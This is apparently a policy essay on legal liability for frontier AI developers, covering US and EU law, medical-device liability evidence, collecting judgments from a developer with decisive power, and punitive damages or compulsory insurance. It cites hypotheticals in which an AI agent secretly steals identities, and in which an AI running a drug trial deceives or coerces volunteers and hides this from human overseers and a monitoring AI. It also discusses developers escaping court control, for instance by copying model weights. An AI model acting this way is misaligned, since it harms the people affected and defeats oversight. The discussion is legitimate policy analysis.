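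In spring 2026, the Illinois legislature was considering a true liability shield, SB 3444. Developers that published safety plans would not be liable for mass harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. On this description, a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe damages for seriously injuring 90 people but nothing for seriously injuring 100. The rule would be uniform and leave the ranking of developers unchanged, but only by removing the threat of damages for most catastrophes.

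Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, would make developers liable for some wrongs that nobody intended. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort and neither the user nor any company that modified the system could reasonably have foreseen it. In California, a 2026 law on companion chatbots exposes companies that break its child-safety rules to significant civil liability, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

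Of the bills in Congress, the AI LEAD Act would go furthest. It would cover financial, reputational and emotional harm, which negligence law often excludes. It would also make developers strictly liable for defective and unreasonably dangerous systems, however much care they took. But a victim who blamed a system's design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design was available, which is close to what a negligence claim requires. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

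The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would mainly create duties to audit and report. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would go to the government. The bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying the order. A developer that defied an order for 30 days would owe up to $300 million for each violation, far less than the $17 billion that a month's delay cost in the earlier example. The threat of criminal charges for wilful violations might matter more.

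The bill's heaviest duties apply only to developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. This spares smaller firms the fixed cost of constant outside assessment, but it could also leave a fast-growing rival with lighter duties than the leader.

Congress could also change liability through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own audit and reporting duties but preserve generally applicable laws, which would normally include negligence law. In November, its Democratic sponsor proposed that stricter state laws survive as well, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Senate Commerce Committee analysis warned that a broader proposal, a ban on state AI regulation, would also block wrongful-death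 and product liability claims, because the Supreme Court counts such claims as regulation.

But preemption need not weaken liability. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model statute by the policy writer Dean Ball, would pause state AI rules for three years and strengthen the role of the common law, the judge-made rules that include negligence.

Senate negotiators are considering a federal duty of care together with an override of state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue under the new duty. If only the government could enforce it and the override also covered state tort claims, developers might owe victims less than they do now. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and could change or replace the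 bill.

### European law

The European Union is making liability for harm more uniform. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury or certain damage to property and data. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

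A foreign developer cannot easily avoid the directive by staying outside the EU, because victims can also claim against the company that imports its product. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses or systems that a developer uses only in-house. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business activity. This exemption might cover some downloadable models, but a company that builds such a model into a commercial product can still be liable.

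The EU has abandoned a companion proposal on negligence, the AI Liability Directive. The 2022 proposal would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the laws of the 27 member states.

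## What product liability has done to firms' research and innovation

The argument from competitiveness assumes that lawsuits make companies innovate less. Economists have tested this mainly on US manufacturers, especially makers of medical devices. Liability might change how much research an industry does, what the research is for, or which firms do it. The argument about reckless rivals depends on the last of these effects, which economists have studied least.

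### Why liability can raise or lower research

Liability makes a risky product more expensive to sell, but it also makes research into safer versions more valuable. *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1992) describes such research as a series of draws, in which a firm tries one design after another until it finds one that is safe enough to sell.

In this example, which uses new numbers, each try costs 2, and a design's chance of causing harm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The finished product earns 30 before research costs and damages. The firm keeps trying as long as another try would reduce its expected damages by more than 2.

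| Damages if the product does harm | Highest risk the firm accepts | Average research spending | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 28 |
| 50 | 28% | 7 | 16 |
| 100 | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 14% | 14 | 2 |
| 400 | Firm does not start | 0 | 0 |

Research spending rises with damages until damages reach 225. At that point the product is no longer worth developing, and spending drops to zero. In an industry with many products of different value, total research spending would probably rise and then fall more gradually.

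The same table shows how liability could favour a reckless firm. If damages are 400, a firm that can pay them in full stays out of the market, while a firm that can pay only 50 develops the product and accepts a risk of up to 28 percent.

### Insurance costs, damage caps and research

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found a similar pattern among large US manufacturers in the mid-1980s. They compared what firms spent on liability insurance with their research intensity (research spending relative to sales). Higher liability costs went with more innovation when those costs were low to moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the sample average, liability raised research intensity by 15 percent. The link was stronger for research into products than into production processes, as one would expect if firms were trying to make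 their products safer.

This study mainly measures the amount of research. It compares different firms over a few years, so research may partly drive insurance costs, since firms that do more research may sell newer products that cost more to insure. If the pattern applies to AI at all, today's insurance costs would put frontier developers in the range where research rises with those costs, because they seem to buy very little cover. But the threat of a huge uninsured judgment could affect research very differently from a small premium.

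Better evidence on cause and effect comes from US states that capped damages for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied how these caps affected patents for medical instruments between 1985 and 2005. They focused on the liability of the doctors who use the instruments, not the firms that make them. A doctor who fears lawsuits may avoid a risky new device but may also buy a safer one.

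Suppose every bad outcome costs a doctor an expected 500 in malpractice claims, and a cap reduces this to 200. The doctor picks the device with the highest benefit to the patient minus expected liability:

| Device | Benefit | Chance of a bad outcome | Value to the doctor before the cap | Value after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 5% | 25 | 40 |
| New and safer | 45 | 3% | 30 | 39 |
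| New and riskier | 60 | 8% | 20 | 44 |

After the cap, an inventor can sell the doctor the riskier device, which was not possible before, but can no longer sell the safer one. Theory alone cannot show which kind of invention matters more.

Galasso and Luo found that caps reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14 percent, so the demand for safer devices seems to have been the stronger force. Most of the effect came after five years. It was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and close to zero in dentistry and optics. Patents for other measuring and testing instruments did not change. Caps had no clear effect on either the most or the least valuable patents, as measured by citations from later patents. Galasso and Luo also checked that the result did not depend on the largest device makers, but they did not examine whether caps moved research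 from careful firms to careless ones.

The evidence from two other industries, one of them vaccines, is harder to interpret. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by Finkelstein, which found that three policies encouraging the use of existing vaccines were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. One of the three was a 1986 federal scheme that pays people injured by childhood vaccines from a fund and shields the manufacturers from most lawsuits. The other two raised demand, so the overall figure doesn't isolate the shield's effect. It also measures only the amount of research, not who did it.

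A 1994 federal law ended most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, resumed production after the law passed. Its return suggests that liability can affect which firms stay in a market. Before that, an established manufacturer could face claims over thousands of planes it had sold decades earlier, a risk newcomers didn't have. But one company's decision is weak evidence about innovation, since demand for small planes was changing too.

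### What firms do while they are being sued

A lawsuit might push a firm to replace a dangerous product quickly, but it also takes money and managers' attention away from research. Lawyers may advise against a safer design while a case is open, because plaintiffs can use the change as evidence that the original was defective.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, tested the overall effect of litigation on 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. The paper, published in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026, covers mass lawsuits in federal courts, with more than 215,000 individual cases against 16 of the firms. Galasso and Luo measured new products by applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

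In a normal year, a firm had a 37 percent chance of applying to sell a new device in a product category where it was sued at some point. While a lawsuit was active, that chance fell by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent. A typical lawsuit lasted seven years. Applications returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the lawsuit ended, and they did not fall in the firm's other product categories.

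The size of the drop is uncertain. When Galasso and Luo allow for each firm's trends in very narrow areas of technology, the estimate falls by half and is only weakly significant. Two changes in federal policy support the direction of the result. One was *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that protected devices from many state liability claims if they had passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices became less common afterward.

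The other was an FDA programme that, between 1999 and 2019, kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of its public database. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but hidden reports made no difference. Laws that make AI developers disclose incidents could therefore raise expected liability even if tort law stays the same.

The firms applied for more patents during lawsuits rather than cutting back on research, and a larger share of those patents concerned safety. Devices they introduced during and after lawsuits had fewer reports of deaths and injuries, but this is only suggestive without data on how many patients used each device. Evidence from *Riegel* suggests that liability also affects the direction of innovation. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) finds that after the ruling, approvals rose more in high-risk categories than in low-risk ones, as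 one would expect if liability had been discouraging risky products.

The study also found that other firms in the same product category introduced fewer new devices, although nobody was suing them. Their slowdown was about half as large as the defendant's. If a defendant and one rival had each launched half of the new devices, the rival's share would rise to about 57 percent during the lawsuit. Rivals therefore gained share, but far less than if they had kept introducing devices at their usual rate. Because the study covered only large firms, it cannot show whether a small newcomer with little to lose would also have slowed down.

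### When suppliers withdraw

Liability did much more damage to innovation when it fell on suppliers. In 1990 Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt as patients sued over implants that had broken up. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from these sales. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it over $40 million.

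DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and others did the same after similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, use a simple model to explain why a supplier might leave the implant market. Suppose the values implant makers place on a unit of material are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the material costs nothing to produce. A supplier with no competitors charges 0.5 and sells to half of them. If each sale also brings expected liability of 0.4, it charges 0.7 and sells to 30 percent. Once expected liability reaches 1, no implant maker would pay more than that, so the supplier leaves. It still has a reason to develop better materials for its other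 markets.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants such as heart valves and artificial hips with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits had started. After 1990, implant patenting was 36 percent lower than they would otherwise have expected. Their preferred estimate put applications to the FDA for high-risk implants at about half what they would otherwise have been. But they found no sign of a fall in patents for the polymers themselves, even at DuPont.

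Patenting fell by between 18 and 38 percent in every size group, but it fell less among the six largest patent holders than among other firms. The largest firms could offer suppliers insurance and promise to cover their legal costs. In this case, liability favoured richer firms over poorer ones, which is the opposite of what the argument about reckless rivals predicts.

Implant patenting by US firms also fell significantly compared with patenting by foreign firms, which supports the concern about foreign rivals in that argument. Foreign implant makers faced the same liability when they sold in the United States, but they could more easily buy from suppliers that American patients were unlikely to sue.

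In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting began to recover four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, though that figure does not subtract any benefit from fewer faulty implants.

They suggest that something similar could happen in AI, where small start-ups depend on large suppliers. A chip maker is in roughly DuPont's position, since it sells a general-purpose input and does not design the system that causes harm. But AI developers are among the chip makers' most important customers, so a chip maker would lose far more than DuPont did if it stopped supplying them. US export controls also give foreign developers worse access to advanced chips than American developers have, whereas foreign implant makers had better access to materials than their American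 rivals.

Frontier developers are also suppliers. If courts held them responsible for everything start-ups did with their models, the developers might stop serving hospitals or banks while continuing to train more capable models for everyone else. Liability would then suppress useful applications without slowing the race, just as it suppressed implants without slowing research into polymers.

### Why competition and liability are often studied separately

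Economists who study product liability pay surprisingly little attention to how many firms are competing. Trout traces this to Shavell's result that, under simple assumptions, a government can choose its liability rules and its competition policy independently of each other. Daughety and Reinganum explain the result in later work.

Suppose each user of a software product expects to lose $5 a month to its faults, and a precaution costing $2 a month per user would reduce this to $1. Users who understand the risk will pay $4 more for the safer version. A monopolist takes the precaution because it gains $2 per user. A firm in a crowded market takes it because without it, the firm would save $2 but have to charge $4 less. If the law makes firms pay for the harm, they still take the precaution, because spending $2 saves them $4. The number of firms affects the price and how many people buy the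 product, but not how safe it is.

The result is weaker if users cannot see the risk, because firms then gain less from reducing it. Trout also points to safety research that a firm must pay for before it sells anything. If a research programme costs $50 million and is worth $1 to each user, a monopolist with 100 million users will pay for it, but none of five firms with 20 million users each will. Competition can also make firms too careful if their products are so similar that a small improvement in safety attracts many of their rivals' customers.

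The separation no longer holds when the victims are not customers. Suppose the same faults harm bystanders, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems. Users will not pay $4 more to prevent that, so only liability gives firms a financial reason to take the precaution. If courts make them pay for a third of the harm, the precaution saves them $1.33 but costs $2, so they skip it. Each user then imposes $3.33 a month of uncompensated harm on other people. If competition lowers the price and doubles the number of users from 1 million to 2 million, this harm rises from $3.3 million to $6.7 million a month. More competition may still be worthwhile, but a government cannot judge that without knowing what share of the harm courts make firms pay for.

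A race causes another problem, even when only customers are at risk. In the software example, the precaution costs $2 per user whatever other firms do. In a race, its main drawback is a lower chance of finishing first, and the size of that drawback depends on how many rivals the firm has and how close they are. In Baumann and Heine's patent race, firms push harder for an early launch when they have more competitors, even though the victims are buyers. Analyses of frontier AI therefore have to consider liability and competition together.

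### From medical devices to frontier AI

The device makers in these studies had many products, could insure against most of the harm they caused, and were not competing for a single large prize. A firm that introduced no new hip implants during a lawsuit could keep selling pacemakers and return to hips later. A frontier AI developer usually sells many services built on a few models, so a lawsuit over one model could affect most of its business. If its rivals gained a decisive lead before the case ended, it might never catch up.

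If AI releases fell by 40 percent, as new devices did, a developer that released a new model every three months would release one every five, which would be a serious delay. But the device makers applied for more patents while they launched fewer products, and an AI developer could likewise keep improving models that it did not sell. It might then lose customers without losing much of its lead. Liability that delayed only public releases would reduce harm to users but do little about the risks of systems that a developer runs in-house.

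Device makers also need the FDA's permission to sell most of their riskier products, so a reckless newcomer cannot skip testing and take the market while a careful firm is in court. American AI developers need no comparable permission to release a model. Regulation may therefore partly explain why defendants' rivals in the device industry gained only modestly, and rivals in an unregulated race could gain more.

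The increase in safety research is more encouraging, and it might carry over to AI if developers can predict which precautions would reduce their liability. It would help less if developers responded by moving faster, as they do in Gan's model. It could also come too late. The effect of damage caps on patents took about five years to appear, and the typical medical device lawsuit lasted seven. Some forecasters expect the decisive period of AI development to end sooner than that.

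## Collecting a judgment from a developer that has gained decisive power

Someone harmed by a developer during the race might win in court only after the race has ended. By then the developer could be far more powerful than when it caused the harm, and the victim would still have to collect the judgment.

### How much power it takes to avoid paying

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". The level required depends on the circumstances, and the wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

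A developer can avoid paying damages with much less power than that. It may only need a government willing to protect it. Three cases are worth separating:

- a very rich firm that is still subject to the courts
- a firm that its government will not let fail, perhaps because the armed forces depend on its models
- a firm that can ignore the courts

Only a firm that can ignore the courts comes close to Bostrom's definition, and even that firm might be unable to rule anyone else. Firms can also move from one case to another. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points to periods when companies captured the state or took on some of its features, such as the Gilded Age in the United States and the era of Britain's East India Company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which he calls AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments and mentions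 their data centres, expertise and possible influence over tens or hundreds of millions of users.

### From verdict to payment

Suppose a jury orders a developer to pay $20 billion. The developer can usually postpone payment during an appeal by posting a bond that guarantees the money if it loses. After the appeals, the victims' lawyers can obtain a writ that sends marshals or a sheriff to seize the developer's property, and court orders that require its banks to hand over its deposits. Courts rarely jail anyone just for owing money, but a judge can fine or jail executives for contempt if they hide assets or disobey an order to surrender them. All of this ultimately depends on police who will use force if they have to.

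A very rich firm can fight hard at trial and on appeal, but it has to pay if it loses. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues propose that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits, such as profits above 1 percent of the world's economic output. They worry about a similar problem, that a company that rich could defeat legal challenges, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher reasons that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the promise for that year.

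By the same reasoning, a developer facing a $20 billion judgment would spend $2 billion on lawyers if that cut its chance of losing by more than 10 percentage points. The prospect of that legal bill would still deter it somewhat from causing harm. But the developer might also have better legal AI than its victims. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the other side access to any AI that would help the company in litigation, and making the company pay the other side's lawyers. A legislature could apply both ideas to injury cases.

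If the government protects a firm, a lawsuit against it may never reach a jury. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to places where they were tortured, because the case risked exposing state secrets. In 2008 Congress gave telephone companies immunity from pending lawsuits over their help with warrantless surveillance. A frontier developer doing secret work for the military could hope for similar treatment.

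The government might also rescue a protected firm that loses the case, once the victims try to seize its assets. The firm's owners could still lose money. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of almost 80 percent, and the existing shareholders lost most of their money. A developer that expects a rescue on those terms still has a financial reason to be careful, unlike one that expects immunity.

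A firm that can ignore the courts might not bother to defend itself in one. The trial could go ahead without it, but marshals could not seize property that the firm was able to protect, and its executives would have no reason to fear being held in contempt.

Orders about the model itself are hard to enforce even against weaker firms. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted a model. The company can quickly copy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. Courts therefore rely on the company's sworn statement, which gives little assurance if nobody can prosecute its executives for perjury.

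Police power could fail even without open defiance. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that if police forces and courts came to rely on AI agents, the people who control those agents could gain unprecedented legal power. A developer that supplied the agents might then control the means of enforcing a judgment against itself. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons obey court orders and legislation instead of blindly following whoever commands them, perhaps with an off switch that judges control.

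### How long a mass lawsuit takes

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon admitted negligence, so the trial mainly concerned whether it had been reckless and how much it owed. *U.S. Supreme Court slashes punitive damages* (Sarro, 2008) reports that a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. An appeals court twice sent the award back for adjustment and then halved it.

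The U.S. Supreme Court ended the main dispute with *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* on 25 June 2008, more than 19 years after the spill. It held that punitive damages in such maritime cases should not exceed compensatory damages, which it took to be $507.5 million. That was about a tenth of the jury's award, or roughly $16,000 for each of the more than 32,000 class members.

If a model caused a disaster in January 2027 and the case moved at the same speed, the jury would reach its verdict around 2032 and the Supreme Court would rule in 2046. Some forecasters have published scenarios in which the decisive stage of AI development is far shorter. In *AI 2027*, AI that outperforms the best human programmers, AI that outperforms the best AI researchers, and superintelligence all arrive within months of each other. In *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of its co-authors, AI passes the human level in mid-2027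 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the same forecasters' earlier model did. That gives courts more time to deal with accidents that happen now, since even a case as slow as Exxon's might reach a jury verdict before the decisive stage was over. The later date would not help someone hurt during that stage if the stage still took only months.

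Exxon's case is also a pessimistic guide, because the company began paying before the final ruling. It spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up, agreed to pay at least $900 million to settle government claims for environmental damage and paid $303 million in voluntary settlements. These sums totaled more than six times the final punitive award. Less than two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP agreed under pressure from the White House to set up a $20 billion fund for claims.

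Appeal bond requirements can also speed up collection. In 1985 a Texas jury ordered the oil company Texaco to pay about $10.5 billion for interfering with a rival's takeover deal. Texaco could not afford the bond required to delay collection while it appealed. It filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and later that year agreed to pay $3 billion. Many states have since capped these bonds, which makes it easier for a large defendant to keep its money during an appeal.

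Victims have even less control over a developer's money before a verdict. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets just to make sure it can pay a future judgment. State law sometimes allows plaintiffs to attach property before a verdict, but otherwise a developer can spend its cash on more chips while the lawsuit continues.

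Courts add interest to unpaid judgments, which makes stalling less profitable. But interest does not compensate victims for the chance that the developer will be too powerful to collect from by the time they win.

### Discounting liability before the race ends

Expected immunity can weaken deterrence even if a developer never defies a court. A developer that thinks it might be beyond the courts' reach after winning can take more risk today. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* similarly notes that a developer's expected gain from breaking a contractual promise depends on how likely a court is to enforce that promise.

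In the simple race between two developers, the winner's average damages after a disaster, L, already allow for the ordinary ways of escaping payment, but they assume that the courts still function and the winner still obeys them. Let q be the probability that a judgment can still be enforced. Expected damages fall to qL, and break-even safety becomes

b = (qL − k)/(1 − k + qL)

when qL is greater than the retained share, k, and 0 otherwise. The table uses k = 0.5 and L = 1, and gives the leader a lead of 0.2.

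| Chance that a judgment is enforceable, q | Expected damages, qL | Break-even safety, b | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 47% |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 80% |

A 50% chance of immunity is enough to remove the whole effect of liability here, because the expected damages are then no larger than what the winner keeps. A court could restore the effect by doubling the damages to twice the prize, but the developer would need other assets worth one and a half times the prize to pay them. If the prize is in the trillions, no developer is likely to have that much.

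q depends on which harm the lawsuit is about. A developer escapes liability for an accident during the race only if it later wins. Suppose three evenly matched labs each have a one-in-three chance of winning, and the winner has a 50 percent chance of ending up beyond the reach of courts. For an accident today, q is then about 83 percent. For a disaster caused by the system that wins the race, q is 50 percent, because the developer has already won. The prospect of immunity therefore weakens deterrence most for the systems likely to be the most dangerous.

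However, a developer whose new system has just caused a disaster may be unable to defy a judgment, especially if the system didn't work as intended. The relevant q is the chance of enforcement after a disaster, which could be higher than the chance of enforcement against a winner whose system works well.

Pending lawsuits can also give a developer more reason to race. Suppose the prize is $1 trillion and the developer faces $100 billion in claims that it would escape by winning. Winning is then worth $1.1 trillion, so a month's delay that lowers its chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points costs $18.7 billion instead of $17 billion. Liability for past harm therefore gives this developer slightly more reason to hurry. Ramakrishnan has a similar worry about companies that speed up to survive a ruinous judgment, but here the company hopes never to pay.

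A commenter on LessWrong told Weil they feared that tort law would discourage only small incidents, and only when the company responsible could not take control of the future before the courts resolved an enormous and complicated case. Weil partly agreed. He replied that his framework can deter a large disaster only if smaller, more likely incidents are associated with it, so it would work poorly if such warnings were rare or if developers expected them to be. He was not sure that any politically viable policy would do much about disasters that come without such warnings.

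Weil's reply addresses whether there will be an early incident to sue over, but not whether the lawsuit would finish in time. With the advance legislation he recommends, developers would know sooner what they might owe, but a judgment against the winner would be no easier to collect. Collecting payments in advance would avoid that problem.

### What could keep a winner within reach

The best-supported reason to expect courts to still matter is that developers depend on things a state can take away. They need chips, electricity, banks and staff, and nearly all of Anthropic's spending commitments are for computing power and infrastructure. Data centres are hard to hide or move. Amodei credits export controls on chips with much of America's lead over China, and a government that can keep chips from another country could presumably keep them from a company at home.

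These forms of dependence exist today, but it is conjecture that they would continue after a developer gained a decisive advantage. The developer's existing chips would keep working after its suppliers cut it off. Staff may also become less of a constraint, because employees who have little to do with running a system have less power to stop it. Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products. A state might also choose not to act if its own armed forces or economy relied on the developer.

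Managers might also expect to lose the race, and so expect to pay judgments like anyone else. Overconfident managers, however, would discount liability too much. At most one developer can win a winner-take-all race, so if three developers each put their own chances above a half, at least two are probably too confident. Nobody has published good evidence of what managers privately believe.

A winner's advantage could be partial or brief. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously but report two doubts about it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others think espionage could make any lead short-lived. Leads in recent years have been short, which supports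 the second doubt, but no developer in that period had a system that could improve itself without human help.

If the developer's advantage is brief, slow courts weaken deterrence less. A money judgment from a California court lasts ten years, and the victims can renew it. A developer that could not be forced to pay in 2028 might have to pay in 2035, provided the victims had sued in time and the developer still had the money.

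A winner might also want lawful title to its gains. Shares, patents and customers' debts are valuable largely because courts enforce them, and a company that openly defied a judgment would put the rest of its property at risk. This gives a rich firm a strong reason to obey the law now, but the reason is more speculative for a developer whose AI could produce most of what its owners wanted without customers or contracts. A winner that stayed within the law might still lose much of its prize to the state. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that extreme wealth and mass unemployment could create immense political pressure to tax or expropriate that wealth.

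The United States did not use its early monopoly on nuclear weapons to take over the world, which is some evidence that people with overwhelming power hold back from using it. But according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the reasons for such restraint would not apply to an AI system acting for itself. Refusing to pay a judgment is also much easier than conquest. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations for mining its harbours and supporting armed rebels. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a United Nations resolution calling on it to comply, and Nicaragua dropped the case five years later without collecting any damages.

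Amodei's example of the East India Company gives more reason to hope that a state can regain control, though slowly. The company had its own army and governed much of India, and the British government lent it £1.4 million in 1773 when it was close to collapse. Parliament gradually tightened supervision of the company and took over its territories in 1858, about a century after the company began to conquer them.

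## Charging for risk before the race is decided

Several proposals would make developers pay before the race ends, while courts still have power over them, or make someone else cover what a bankrupt developer cannot pay. Others would make the prize smaller.

We can test most of these ideas on one example. A developer can release a model now, with a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, or test it for another month and halve the risk. The testing prevents an expected $20 billion of harm, but the delay costs the developer $17 billion in expected winnings, as before. If a court could collect $237 billion, roughly what Anthropic has after its share sales, ordinary liability would make the testing worth at most $4.7 billion to the developer, so it would release the model now.

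### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make AI developers pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. Unable to find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers and a second AI system monitoring it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people. A jury awards them $10 million in compensation and finds that releasing the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The developer therefore pays the expected cost of that risk, $2 billion, in punitive damages, which is 200 times the compensation.

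A multiplier of 200 is high enough only if a near miss is certain to happen. If one such release in ten led to a near miss, the developer would expect to pay only a tenth of the $2 billion. If N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, and C is the compensation the developer should expect to pay for smaller accidents, then multiplying every compensation award by N/C makes expected punitive damages equal to N. Here N is $2 billion, and a one-in-ten chance of a $10 million accident makes C $1 million, so the multiplier is 2,000 and the punitive award is $20 billion.

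In the testing example, N is $40 billion without the extra month and $20 billion with it. The table assumes that testing does not change the chance of a near miss and that the developer can pay at most $237 billion.

| Chance of a near miss | Award without testing | Award with testing | Expected saving from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 20% | $200 billion | $100 billion | $20 billion |
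| 10% | $400 billion | $200 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 5% | $800 billion | $400 billion | Nothing |

When near misses are common, the awards get the developer to test, which ordinary liability could not do, but when near misses are rare, the awards have to be so large that the developer cannot pay them. At 5 percent, a near miss would bankrupt the developer whether or not it had tested.

Weil concedes in a comment under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that a developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. The formula partly guards against this. Halving the chance of a near miss doubles the multiplier, so expected punitive damages stay the same. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, such measures reduce expected punitive damages only if they eliminate compensable harm altogether.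 But this protection, too, fails once awards exceed what the developer can pay. If the developer cut the chance of a near miss from 20 to 5 percent, an untested model's expected punitive damages would fall from $40 billion to about $12 billion, even if a catastrophe remained just as likely.

Weil proposes larger awards when the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. The clinical trial would lead to a large award, because better ways of detecting deception would help with both, while an arithmetic mistake in a dose would lead to a small one.

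American law restricts punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, though Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The constitutional limits are harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. Nine times the compensation in the clinical trial is $90 million, less than 5 percent of the amount Weil calculates.

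The Court has sometimes allowed more. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it described the relevant potential harm as harm the plaintiff could have suffered. Most potential victims of an AI catastrophe would not be plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a near miss, so the potential harm to them might not support a larger award.

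Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' estimates of catastrophic risk would vary widely and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Weil replies to the concern about juries in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, arguing that their mistakes do little damage if they are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. That argument holds only if developers can pay the full awards. If half of juries awarded nothing and half awarded $400 billion, the average award would be $200 billion, but a developer with $237 billion would pay less than $119 billion on average.

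The economist Robin Hanson proposed a forerunner of Weil's scheme, called "foom liability" after a slang term for runaway self-improvement. Courts would check for a list of danger signs and increase punitive damages by a fixed formula for each one present. This would limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil told AXRP that the formula seemed arbitrary and that many of the signs are matters of degree. If each sign doubled the damages, for instance, a jury unsure whether a system was improving itself would have to either double the award or leave it unchanged.

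### Compulsory insurance

Insurers charge for risk without waiting for a near miss. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. In the AXRP interview, he suggests that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a system might do and base the required cover on that estimate. The developer could then release the system if it could afford a policy. It would pay the premium in advance, so it could not avoid that charge by winning the race. The insurer, which gains no power from the race, would still have to pay the victims.

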